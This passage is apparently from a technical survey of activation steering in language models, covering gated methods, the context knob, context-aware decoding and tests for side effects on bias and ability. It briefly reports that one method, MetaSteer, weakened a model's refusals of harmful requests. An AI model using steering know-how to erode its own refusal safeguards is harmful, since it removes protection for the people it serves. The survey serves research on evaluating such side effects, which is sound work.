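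CAST was tested on both targeted and untargeted inputs, but the untargeted ones were easy to tell apart from the targeted ones. The harmful prompts came from a safety benchmark and the harmless ones from a collection of everyday instructions, so the two sets also differ in topic and style. A harmless question about poisons might trigger the gate far more often than a request to name two countries that use the euro. In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues rewrote the same 1,300 instructions to involve hate speech, legal opinions, health advice and other topics, which is closer to a set of counterfactual pairs. Gates for single topics could still make the model refuse selectively. Restricting a model to one topic worked better when that topic was semantically distant from the others, so it worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions.

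### Gating by probability

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS), first released in December 2025, replaces CAST's single decision with a probability gate for every token and layer. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) train the probes on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. They average the activations over each sentence, reduce the averages to five dimensions and fit a logistic regression. During steering, the regression's output for each token sets the fraction of the full steering strength applied to it.

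The table shows how often three models produced toxic text in response to prompts designed to elicit it. For each method, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues chose the strength that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5% and lowering MMLU scores by at most 3%.

| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
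| Constant steering | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Constant vector with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

CAST did much worse here than in its original tests. Its best gates had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 70% to 73%, compared with the 67% that a gate that always fires would score on a balanced set. In Gemma 2, the gate fired so rarely that toxicity fell little and general abilities hardly changed. Good scores on untargeted text are therefore uninformative unless the experimenter also knows t.

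The DSAS probes classified 76% to 80% of 600 new comments correctly. If a threshold gate had t = 0.76 and f = 0.24, changing the gap by 1 would move the untargeted cases by 0.46. For a probability gate, t and f become the average gate values in the two groups, which can be closer together. Suppose a probe accurately gives half the cases a 0.8 probability of being toxic and the other half 0.2. The gate then averages 0.68 on toxic cases and 0.32 on neutral ones, a difference of 0.36. Applying a threshold of 0.5 to the same probe would give averages of 0.8 and 0.2, a difference of 0.6. The advantage of DSAS over CAST therefore probably comes from better probes and from deciding token by token, not from using a probability.

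When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues added heavy noise to the training activations, the gate stayed near 0.5 for all inputs, and the results approached those of constant steering at half strength. They regard this as a safe fallback. For someone who wants to change sensitivity, it is an easily overlooked failure, because t = f = 0.5 still lowers toxicity but leaves the gap unchanged.

Perplexity and MMLU measure damage to ordinary text, but they don't measure whether steering also moved ordinary answers in the steered direction. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues measured this with an image generator. They aimed to make its pictures blurry when a prompt mentioned a chosen concept, such as bananas, and tested six concepts with 16 matching and 16 unrelated prompts each. As the strength rose, constant steering blurred both groups about equally, which is a change in level. DSAS blurred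 the matching pictures much more than the unrelated ones, so it changed the generator's sensitivity to the concept.

### Gating individual entries

GAPS, published in September 2026, keeps the CAST or DSAS gate and adds two filters that select which entries of the activation to push. The first is fixed in advance and keeps only entries whose values clearly differ between examples of the unwanted and the wanted behaviour. The second checks each remaining entry at every token and selects it only if its current value is more likely under the unwanted behaviour than under the wanted one, assuming the entry's values are normally distributed under each.

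The second filter should reduce the effect of false alarms. In harmless text, many entries will already have values typical of the desired behaviour, so steering changes fewer entries when the gate misfires. The untargeted cases then move by less than f·α(w · v), even if f does not fall.

Fereidouni and colleagues report toxicity under the same limits on perplexity and MMLU, but they measure MMLU by the probability of the correct option. In Gemma-3 4B, toxicity fell from 6.52% to 3.52% with DSAS alone and to 0.48% with both filters added. In Qwen-3 1.7B, it fell from 6.42% to 4.06% with DSAS alone and to 2.32% with both filters. In Gemma, perplexity was higher with both filters (16.54) than with DSAS alone (15.76). But the second filter by itself lowered toxicity to 1.26% with a perplexity of 15.29, so higher perplexity does not explain the whole improvement.

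The filters also helped remove concepts such as "baby" or "church" from a model's text. With DSAS alone, the concepts appeared in Gemma-3's output 68% as often as without steering. Adding the filters lowered this to 53%. To measure the effect on untargeted inputs, Fereidouni and colleagues again rely on Wikipedia perplexity and MMLU, which could miss changes in the tone or content of harmless answers.

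### Linear gates and learned adapters

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues use a linear gate in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026). They take the steering direction v from a probe, then learn the weights c and c₀ from as few as ten prompts paired with desired completions. Because the score can be negative, one vector can push in opposite directions within a single answer. In one test, steering made the sentiment of one field in a structured text more positive and another more negative, which a constant strength cannot do.

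With every type of probe, this linear gate had a higher average success rate than constant steering across 11 tasks and four models. DSAS did no better than constant steering and sometimes did worse, which seems to contradict its results on toxicity. Hsu and colleagues point out that DSAS multiplies all its gates by one strength, so it cannot set the strength separately for each layer. The tasks may also matter, because every test prompt in the main comparison called for steering, so a gate could gain nothing by leaving some prompts alone. Hsu and colleagues tested separately how much steering towards one task interfered with others.

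*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026), also from September, steers without a probe. It uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers to train small additions to the matrices that a model uses to compute attention. The additions stay fixed after training, but their effect depends on the activations that pass through them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored an average of 1.55 out of 2 on a benchmark for steering towards a named concept, compared with 1.32 for prompting.

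Jafari and colleagues also steered models towards five emotions in the dictator game and the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject an offer. They awarded two points if behaviour shifted in the same direction as in people, one if the shift was ambiguous and none if it was opposite, for a maximum of 30. The six models scored between 15 and 22 with MetaSteer, and between 11 and 18 with the reference method. If each shift were equally likely to go either way, the expected score would be 15, so most of these results are close to chance. The scores also measure shifts in the level of giving or accepting, not in how that level depends on anything in the game.

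Jafari and colleagues found that MetaSteer generally caused small changes in untargeted abilities, as measured by MMLU and a test of truthfulness, but in some contexts it weakened refusals of harmful requests. Such a method has no explicit gate, and therefore no t or f to check, so only counterfactual pairs can establish which sensitivities it has changed.

### Does the probe read gender or occupation?

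A probe trained to detect gender may instead detect something associated with gender. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of nurses and engineers, and 80% of the nurses but only 20% of the engineers are women. A probe that detects only occupation will classify gender correctly 80% of the time. Used as a gate for women, it has t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, so the predicted change in the gap is 0.6·α(w · v).

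That prediction holds for the dataset as a whole but not for any counterfactual pair. The gate fires on every nurse and no engineer, so t = f = 1 among nurses and t = f = 0 among engineers. Steering therefore doesn't change the gap between men and women with the same job, but it shifts nurses relative to engineers by the full α(w · v).

A conditional probe can detect this problem. Despite the similar name, it has nothing to do with conditional steering: it tests what the activations contain beyond some other information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on a baseline B together with the activations φ, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activations. The result is the difference in performance:

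Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0])

In the example, B is the person's occupation, which by itself predicts gender with 80% accuracy. If adding the activations raises accuracy to 95%, they contain information about gender beyond what occupation provides, whereas if accuracy stays at 80%, the probe has detected no such information. Comparing a probe on the activations alone with one on occupation alone would be less informative, because the activations might contain some extra information about gender but represent occupation poorly, and the effects on accuracy could cancel out.

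Hewitt and colleagues found a similar effect with parts of speech, using each word's input vector, which ignores context, as the baseline. In the ordinary comparison, later layers of the language model RoBERTa appeared to lose information about parts of speech. With the conditional probe, they found that these layers mainly lose information that can be predicted from the word alone, while information from the context persists into deeper layers.

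For another kind of conditional probe, an experimenter trains and tests a separate gender probe within each occupation, such as one on nurses and one on engineers. Always guessing "woman" is right for 80% of nurses, so accuracy is misleading and AUC is a better measure. An AUC of 0.5 within each occupation means the probe detected no gender information apart from the job. Separate probes need more data, but they can detect gender even if its direction differs between occupations, in which case a single linear probe on the pooled data may miss it. If a probe trained on nurses also works on engineers, one gate can serve both.

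Even a probe that passes these tests shows only that gender is readable, not that the model uses it, as with severity in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' triage models. The "usable information" that Hewitt and colleagues measure is information the probe can use. To test whether a model uses a variable, an experimenter has to change the direction the probe reads, for instance by removing it, and check with counterfactual pairs whether b changes.

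A gate can work without such use, because it reads the variable along c and pushes the answer along v. In triage, it could therefore raise the sensitivity to severity where rescaling would do nothing. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) uses one set of directions to detect where a model may be reciting its training data and another to correct it. The best direction for steering can also be poor for reading. Hsu and colleagues found that directions learned by fine-tuning steered models effectively but detected the corresponding concepts only slightly better than random directions did.

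## Steering a direction that sets the weight of other information

Gates and interaction terms change sensitivity by pushing different inputs by different amounts. A vector that is the same for every input can also change it, if the network multiplies the quantity that the vector shifts by another quantity. A linear readout does no such multiplying, but the layers before it do. A simple model of the result is

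log odds = a + (b + c·m)x

Here m is something the model computes, such as how much to rely on a document, and c is the amount each unit of m adds to the effect of x. Suppose x is severity, coded as −0.5 for mild cases and +0.5 for severe ones, and let a = 0 and b = c = 0.5.

| m | Effect of x | Mild cases | Severe cases | Average log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.5 (38%) | 0.5 (62%) | 0 |
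| 3 | 2.0 | −1.0 (27%) | 1.0 (73%) | 0 |

A vector that raises m from 1 to 3 in every prompt doubles the effect of severity and leaves the average unchanged. If each unit of α raises m by 1, then β3 = c in the regression with the interaction term. The experimenter doesn't need to know which cases are severe, because the network itself multiplies m by x. If m also directly favours one answer, β2 is also nonzero.

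An attention head multiplies the contents of each earlier token by a weight and adds up the results. The weight depends on how well a "query" vector from the current token matches a "key" vector from the earlier one. If a document token has a weight of 0.2, adding 0.98 to its matching score raises the weight to 0.4 and doubles what the head copies from that token. Adding another 0.98 raises the weight only to 0.64, because weights cannot exceed 1, so the simple equation holds only over a limited range. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) describes vectors trained to increase the attention that heads give to relevant passages. Many transformers also have gated layers, which multiply one function of the activation by another.

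Multiplying a token's weight usually changes the head's response to more than one fact. If a résumé token carries information about both experience and gender, doubling its weight doubles the head's response to both.

### The context knob

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) found the first clear case of such a direction, which controls whether a model answers from the prompt or from what it learned in training. Each of their prompts contains a false statement, a question about the same fact, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to listen only to it. For example, if the statement is "The capital of France is London" and the question is about the capital of France, the correct answer is Paris when the model is told to ignore the context and London otherwise.

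They scored models by pair accuracy, the share of cases in which a model answers correctly under both instructions. A model that always follows the context or always ignores it scores zero, so changing the output level alone cannot produce a high score.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples and then looked for the direction in three steps:

1. **Find the layers.** They took two prompts that differed only in the instruction and copied the attention outputs at the last token from one to the other. Copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer.
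2. **Learn the direction.** At layer 16, they trained a unit vector u so that copying only the part of the activation along u would also switch the answer.
3. **Set the value by hand.** They deleted the instruction from the prompt and replaced the part along u with a constant.

The edit in the third step is

h′ = h − (u · h)u + su

with s = 6 to follow the context and s = −6 to follow memory. The position of the layers suggests that the direction carries the instruction rather than the answer. The context's answer had a low probability until after layer 24, and Minder and colleagues could not transfer either kind of answer without copying layer 24.

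The fine-tuned model reached a pair accuracy of 83% with the knob and 95% with the written instruction. The same direction gave 73% in the original instruct model, which had no training on the task, far better than that model did with the written instruction. The steered base model, which has no instruction training, scored 0% without examples, but with ten examples in the prompt it did better than the steered fine-tuned model. The knob was relatively ineffective in a fine-tuned version of the base model. Minder and colleagues also found directions that worked in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

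The same value of s produces London in one prompt and a different city in another, so a fixed push towards some answer cannot explain these results. The direction instead sets how strongly the answer depends on what the context states. But in every test prompt, the context contradicts the model's memory, so a direction that weakens the influence of memory would give the same results as one that strengthens the influence of the context. Minder and colleagues also used only two settings, so it is unknown whether values in between give partial reliance on the context.

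Across versions of the model, pair accuracy correlated at 0.908 with the distance between the two instructions along u. Minder and colleagues take this as a sign that good models have learned to set the value along u themselves. The correlation is weaker evidence than the steering results, since a model that responds only weakly to the instruction would probably separate the two prompts less in many directions. The models were better at following the context when they could copy the answer from it than when the context changed one step of a calculation.

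### Later tests of the knob

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, compared the knob with ordinary constant steering. For constant steering, they subtracted the average activation for questions with a conflicting passage from the average for the same questions without it, and added the result at the last token in one layer. The table shows how often models gave the answer they were steered towards on NQ-Swap, where the passage names a wrong answer.

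| Model | Memory: unsteered | Memory: knob | Memory: constant vector | Context: unsteered | Context: knob | Context: constant vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 49.4% | 52.3% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.5% | 50.8% | 54.6% | 36.7% | 46.1% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8% | 58.6% | 80.9% | 52.6% | 60.7% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2% | 52.1% | 59.0% | 45.8% | 54.6% | 60.2% |

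Steering worked in both directions in all four models, but in most cases the effect was ten points or less. Vectors from random splits of the data had almost no effect.

The constant vector does more than scale the context's weight. When Lou and colleagues asked questions without a conflicting passage, steering towards the context lowered accuracy from 100% to between 85.5% and 91.7%, depending on the dataset. Changing m in the equation has no effect when there is no passage to weigh, so the vector probably also weakens memory or disturbs the answer in some other way.

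*Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) reports a failed attempt to use the knob to stop models from giving the expected answer when the task calls for a different one. Steering with the original settings hardly changed performance, and other strengths only lowered accuracy. A direction that controls whether a model uses a passage or a remembered fact may therefore not control reliance on prior expectations in general.

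Steering can also move activations much further along a direction than the model ever does. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested whether unsteered models use such a direction. They kept a false claim fixed and changed its authority, from "The grass is definitely purple" to "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". In Qwen2.5-7B, adding four times the average activation difference between the two kinds of prompt raised the rate of following the rumour from 14% to 76%. Of twelve possible colours, the one in the claim gained most in 76% of cases, so the vector mostly strengthened whatever the claim said.

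They then swapped only the naturally occurring values along the direction, at eight layers, between matched prompts. This closed 68% of the gap between high and low authority in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while swaps along random directions closed almost none. These swaps are better evidence than strong steering is that the models themselves use the direction.

But the direction was partly specific to the task. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from colours closed 9% of the gap, while one learned from materials closed 57%. In a test with states and countries, the direction distinguished high from low authority almost perfectly in both, yet swapping values at any single layer changed the answers by less than four percentage points. Lou and colleagues used larger pushes and had more success moving their vector between datasets. With a vector from NQ-Swap,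 Llama answered from memory 83.9% of the time on one new dataset, up from 15.8%, but only 38.9% of the time on another, up from 35.7%.

The method of finding the direction also matters. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) examines how a model chooses between values when something has different values in different "spaces", such as a painting. In Qwen2.5-3B, a difference-of-means direction did no better than random directions, while a trained four-dimensional subspace gave full control. Three random directions at the same layer changed the answer in 2% to 57% of cases, so a single random direction is not an adequate baseline.

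An experimenter could look for a similar direction for severity by contrasting instructions to give severity more or less weight on the same cases. The experimenter would have to add the vector before the layer that combines this weight with the case, just as the knob at layer 16 comes before layer 24. However, the knob controls reliance on a whole passage, so its success does not show that models have a separate weight for severity.

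### Multiplying the effect of the context on the output

An experimenter can get a similar result without editing activations, by running the model twice for every token, with and without the context, and multiplying the difference between the two sets of scores:

new score = (1 + λ) · (score with context) − λ · (score without context)

With λ = −1 the context has no effect, with λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, and with λ = 1 the effect of the context doubles. For a single token the doubling is exact, regardless of what the layers compute. In longer answers, changing an early word also changes the scores of later words.

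This rescales the distance from the answer without context, rather than from a midpoint, so it usually changes the output level as well. Suppose the log odds of an answer are 0 without context, 0.4 with one context and 0.8 with another. With λ = 1, the last two become 0.8 and 1.6. The gap between the contexts doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, but their average also rises from 0.6 to 1.2.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Trusting Your Evidence* and called it context-aware decoding. On NQ-Swap, where following the passage is correct, a setting equivalent to λ = 1 raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 9.6% to 37.7%. In a test that asks for a familiar proverb with an unusual last word, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 50.6%. On unaltered passages, LLaMA also improved, but the larger FLAN-T5 model's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

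*Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) used the same formula to adjust how much answers depend on facts about the user. With the context "I am a toddler", for example, a high λ made an explanation of Newton's second law more childlike. In the main test, Llama-2-7B-chat described films to users who had named a favourite genre. Fifteen people rated 70 descriptions without knowing λ, which ranged from −1 to 3. They tended to rate descriptions generated with a higher λ as more personal, with a correlation of 0.67.

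Setting λ to 3 lowered accuracy on a science quiz by at most 4.6 points, but values of 4 or more usually caused numerical problems. Negative values had less visible effects than positive ones. The second pass about doubled the computation needed to generate text. The method also needs the token scores, which some commercial models do not provide. Steering a direction such as the knob needs only one pass but requires access to the activations.

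Other methods offer similar control. *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) reports that a steering strength of −2 lowered a context-sensitivity score by 15.9 points in LLaMA-3 and 32.8 in Qwen2.5. *Parameters vs. Context* (2025) uses one parameter to shift a model's reliance from the context to its memory. The effect was approximately linear in most models, but it grew more slowly at higher settings in Qwen2.5-7B.

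Amplifying the effect of the context can make a correct answer wrong even when the passage supports it. Suppose the log odds of the correct answer are 3 without the passage and 1 with it, perhaps because the passage mentions other names. The model still answers correctly with the passage, but context-aware decoding with λ = 1 lowers the log odds to −1. In an example from *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026), a model was asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. It answered "Michael Gambon" both without context and with a passage that named him, but context-aware decoding changed the answer to "Richard Harris".

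Tao and Agrawal add a gate that uses the model's scores without context when these are confident and the passage barely changes them. Otherwise, the model uses the scores with context if those are confident, and multiplies the difference between the two sets of scores only in the remaining cases. In their controlled tests, this preserved correct answers better than multiplying every time and made better use of helpful passages.

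Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, found that the comparison itself is one cause of the damage. Deleting the passage usually also removes the instruction to use it, so a single λ multiplies the effects of both. They separated the two effects by replacing either the instruction with its opposite or the passage with an unrelated one. In the median model, replacing the passage lowered the log probability of the model's answer 22 times as much as replacing the instruction did.

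The instruction mattered mainly when the passage contradicted the model's memory. When the passage agreed with the model's memory, the instruction's effect fell by 59% and the passage's effect fell by 31%. Lee, Park and Lim therefore gave the instruction twice the strength of the passage. The table shows the average change in score across six models.

| Method | Passages that contradict memory | Ordinary passages | Correct answers lost on ordinary passages |
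|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | +7.8 points | −2.1 points | 7.1% |
| Separate strengths | +7.2 points | +0.8 points | 3.7% |

The separate strengths require a third pass for every token.

### A changed computation or a push on the answer

Changing m, or any other quantity that later layers use, should have different effects depending on what those layers combine it with. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) turned this into a test in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves, and the next move determines whether that bit changes.

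In a simplified version, the bit is 1 and the next move either keeps it or flips it. An experimenter edits the activations and then sees a 0 as the next bit. The edit may have changed the stored bit to 0 or only pushed the answer towards 0. The experimenter can tell which happened by changing the next move.

| Next move | No edit | Stored bit changed to 0 | Answer pushed towards 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
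| Keep | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the stored bit and the move are both coded as −1 or +1, the log odds of the next bit are proportional to their product. Changing the stored bit therefore raises the log odds under one move and lowers them under the other.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve edited the activation at the token where the model had just written the current state. They added the difference between the average activations for the two values of the bit, restricted to 16 dimensions, and left the written token unchanged. In two versions of the task with different rules, the next bit matched the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases. After edits of the same dimension in random directions, it matched in about 2%.

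The move-swap test keeps the edited state fixed and changes the next move. It uses only cases in which the two moves lead to different bits, and calculates

T = P(bit required by the actual move) − P(bit required by the other move)

On balanced cases, T is about zero if the push ignores the move and 1 if the model always applies the move to the edited state. The results were 0.57 and 0.68, so the model followed the actual move in about 79% and 84% of cases.

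The edit might also have copied over an existing continuation. To test this, Shih, Winnicki and Darve inserted the activation from a real occurrence of the other state where the next bit differed from the one now required. In the version of the task with the weaker results, the model followed the current move 80% of the time and the old continuation 20%. Mistral-7B did better than Qwen on all these tests.

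We can apply the same check to a direction that supposedly sets the weight of a fact by steering both members of a counterfactual pair at the same strength. For the context knob, replacing London with Rome in the passage should change the answer to Rome.

### Function vectors at unnatural sizes

Shih, Winnicki and Darve contrasted the edited bit with function vectors, a common form of constant steering. A function vector is the average output of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. To measure its effect, they shuffled the answers in the demonstrations to hide the task, then added the vector to the last token's activation at one layer.

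The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of the gain from replacing the last token's activation, at that layer and every later one, with the activation from the intact prompt.

| Edit at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Activation from the intact prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |

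At its usual strength, the vector was 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the typical difference between activations for shuffled and intact prompts. The steering worked without recreating the state the model reaches when it does the task normally. In Qwen, the vector was not specific to the task, since three other directions of the same length, taken from prompts or from another task, had effects of 61% to 67%. In Llama, no other direction had an effect above 9%.

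A variant of the move-swap test also counted against the function vectors. Shih, Winnicki and Darve changed which labels stood for the answers. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse, so part of that effect was a push towards particular words.

The success rate alone would not have revealed the difference. On one version of the state-tracking task, adding a function vector produced the intended next bit in 64% of new cases, not far below the 80% achieved by editing the bit directly. But at most 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the 16 dimensions that held the bit.

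These experiments cover one task and one layer for each function vector, chosen because steering worked well there. The stored bit exists because the researchers trained the models to write down every state, so an ordinary model may not store severity, or the weight it gives to severity, in an equally accessible form.

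## Side effects and how to test for them

Steering can produce the intended answer and still disturb much else in the model. An edit meant to change one sensitivity can go wrong in four ways. The table describes them for an edit that should remove gender's effect on hiring decisions and change nothing else.

| Side effect | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The output level drifts | The interview rate over all applicants rises or falls |
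| Sensitivity to legitimate variables changes | Experience or qualifications count for more or less than before |
| Other biases appear | A gap opens or widens for another variable, such as age or dialect |
| Ability or text quality falls | Scores on unrelated tests drop, or written answers become repetitive, irrelevant or false |

A test for one side effect can easily miss the others. A model that has stopped considering job applicants' experience can still do well on MMLU, because MMLU has no questions that involve comparing applicants.

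### How often steering one behaviour changes another

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered about 50 behaviours, such as taking the initiative, one at a time in each of three models. They used only strengths that left the text intact, and had another model score the answers on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, whereas random directions moved the scores by about 0.007. The design could not detect effects smaller than about 0.1, so the true number of side effects may be higher.

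The effects often differed by direction. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. The similarity between two vectors cannot predict this difference because it is the same in both directions. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best alternative measure explained 23%. So steering along a gender vector may still change how much experience counts, even if that vector is at right angles to the experience vector.

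Ong and colleagues could predict with 68% to 78% accuracy, from unsteered activations, whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour. This could help an experimenter decide what to test first. However, all these effects are changes in level, and as of December 2026 nobody seems to have similarly mapped how steering one sensitivity changes others.

### A gender gap that closes in both directions

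A dense retriever is a search model that turns queries and documents into vectors and compares them to rank the documents. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, studied retrievers that score otherwise identical documents differently depending on whether the wording is male, female or neutral. They calculated the average activation difference between male and female versions and added that difference at strengths from −5 to 5.

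When Chen and colleagues added the vector to the input embeddings, which represent the words before the first layer, the gap between male and female versions shrank at both positive and negative strengths. They could not tell whether the vector neutralised gender or acted as noise. Shrinkage in both directions looks more like normalisation or saturation than control of sensitivity. Normalisation or saturation would also reduce the difference between relevant and irrelevant documents. The dataset contains one of each for every query, so comparing their scores at each strength would help settle the question.

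Adding a vector to late attention heads instead moved the preference towards female versions at a strength of 5 and towards male versions at −5. An experimenter could therefore look for a strength at which the average preference is zero. But these heads also respond to words that the query and the document share. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages reduced the gender gaps overall, but not in the comparisons with neutral versions where the gap was largest. There, the neutral word also appeared in the query, as in "when is a partner too tall?". Steering these heads could therefore change how much weight the model gives to matching words, which are a legitimate basis for ranking.

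### Prompts that move the wrong way

A steering vector can have the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on many individual inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, added constant vectors to Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and attitudes. The vectors raised the log odds of the target answer on average but lowered them for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets.

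The answer format may be one reason. A preference for the word "yes", like the one Dong and colleagues found, would help on questions where the target answer is "yes" and hurt where it is "no".

A vector meant to change the output level can also change sensitivity if its effects are uneven. Suppose a vector raises the log odds by 1 for 80% of men's résumés and lowers them by 1 for the other 20%, while for women's résumés the shares are 60% and 40%. The average then rises by 0.6 for men and 0.2 for women, so the gap changes by 0.4. An experimenter should look at the distribution of effects within each group as well as the average.

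Steering worked better when the positive and negative training examples were well separated along the vector, as measured by d′, and when the differences between them pointed in similar directions. Both are easy to check before steering. Braun and colleagues also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, and the resulting vectors worked about equally well, even though the cosine similarity between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Such different vectors may have different side effects, so it could be worth building several and keeping the one that disturbs the model least.

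### Strength and text quality

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered 13 models while they summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. Steering vectors changed the topic, sentiment and reading level of the summaries. Quality was maintained at low strengths but fell substantially when the strength exceeded 2 in either direction. As the strength increased, the models first invented facts that suited the target, such as positive events missing from the source, and then repeated words associated with the vector. Larger models tolerated stronger steering.

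Invented facts are especially dangerous when a model writes before it decides, as Zhou's model did when it described a building and then rated it. A triage model steered towards severity could invent a symptom in its notes and then give a rating that fits the notes but not the patient, so the experimenter also has to check the notes against the original case.

Prompting changed the summaries with almost no loss of quality. Its effects were weaker than those of steering in small models but similar in large ones. Combining a prompt with moderate steering gave the best trade-off. A gate that skipped steering at tokens where the activation was already further along the vector than the average positive example reduced the damage but also weakened the intended effect.

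*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompts and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. It measured how clearly a target concept appeared in the answers and eleven kinds of damage, such as losses in knowledge, mathematics and fluency. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the better of two prompting methods without causing more damage on average. That average weights every kind of damage equally, so someone who cares mainly about one kind could reach a different ranking.

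Steering also tended to do more damage on unfamiliar prompts. In the smaller model, a difference-of-means vector raised concept expression by about 0.31 points out of 2 both in English and in four other languages. But it lowered relevance by 0.27 points in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency by 0.26 points in English and 0.58 in the others. An experimenter who checks the intended effect on new prompts therefore has to measure the side effects on those prompts too.

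Weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the gains. Yang and colleagues conclude that these changes came from concepts tied to the direction, not from a general effect of small disturbances. Reversing the vector is also an easy way to test other side effects. If a side effect reverses too, the vector probably carries something related to it. General disturbance is more likely when the effect appears at both positive and negative strengths, as the shrinking gap did in the retrievers.

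### Predicting failure from the first few tokens

The right steering strength varies widely between concepts and, to a lesser extent, between prompts. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, labelled 1.4 million steered answers from three small models. An answer was under-steered if the target concept was missing, over-steered if it no longer addressed the prompt coherently, and successful otherwise. They then trained a classifier to predict the label from the first six tokens by comparing activations with and without steering.

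The classifier had an average F1 score of about 0.7 across the three labels on concepts that were not in its training data. It recognised 87% to 93% of over-steered answers but mistook 20% to 37% of successes for under-steering. Fan and colleagues also used it to search for a working strength for each prompt. This search achieved about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as many tokens.

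Choosing a strength separately for each prompt is risky when the aim is to change sensitivity. If the search tends to give women's résumés higher strengths than men's, the strength depends on gender, which makes the edit a form of interaction-term steering. Both members of a counterfactual pair should therefore get the same strength. The classifier predicts only whether the concept appears in a coherent answer, so it cannot replace measuring b.

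### Steering against social bias since 2024

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early quantitative study of these side effects. It steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features, directions that an automatic method had found in the model's activations. Scores on two knowledge tests held up at steering strengths from −5 to 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

Raising the strength of a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 had effects that its label did not suggest. It increased gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13% on BBQ, a set of questions that tests for stereotyped answers. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigrants taking jobs. A feature for considering multiple perspectives tended to reduce bias in all nine BBQ categories, with little change in accuracy. A neutrality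 feature also reduced bias but lowered accuracy (Durmus et al., 2024, *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*).

Prompts also had side effects. The model chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when prompted that it generally supported abortion rights, and 51.5% of the time when prompted that it generally opposed abortion. A side effect of steering is therefore not necessarily a reason to use a prompt instead.

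In its experiments, Anthropic added a constant along each feature. It suggested three alternatives for later work: multiplying features that are already active, removing a direction, and changing one feature only when another is active. Researchers have since tried versions of all three. Karvonen and Marks, for example, removed race and gender directions.

Later studies of bias have also found that improvements may not carry over to other tests or other behaviours. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues tuned eight vectors on BBQ, each for a different type of bias. Results improved by an average of 12.8% on BBQ and 8.3% on a second benchmark, but only 1% on a third, StereoSet. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), steering against bias occasionally worsened moral judgement and shifted political views, in different directions in different models. Reasoning remained robust, so a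 reasoning test would have missed these side effects.

*DSO*, a paper from Apple, reports that existing steering methods struggle when the goal is for demographic groups to get the same outcome equally often. This fits the derivation for constant steering. Its own method uses reinforcement learning to optimise the steering for that goal.

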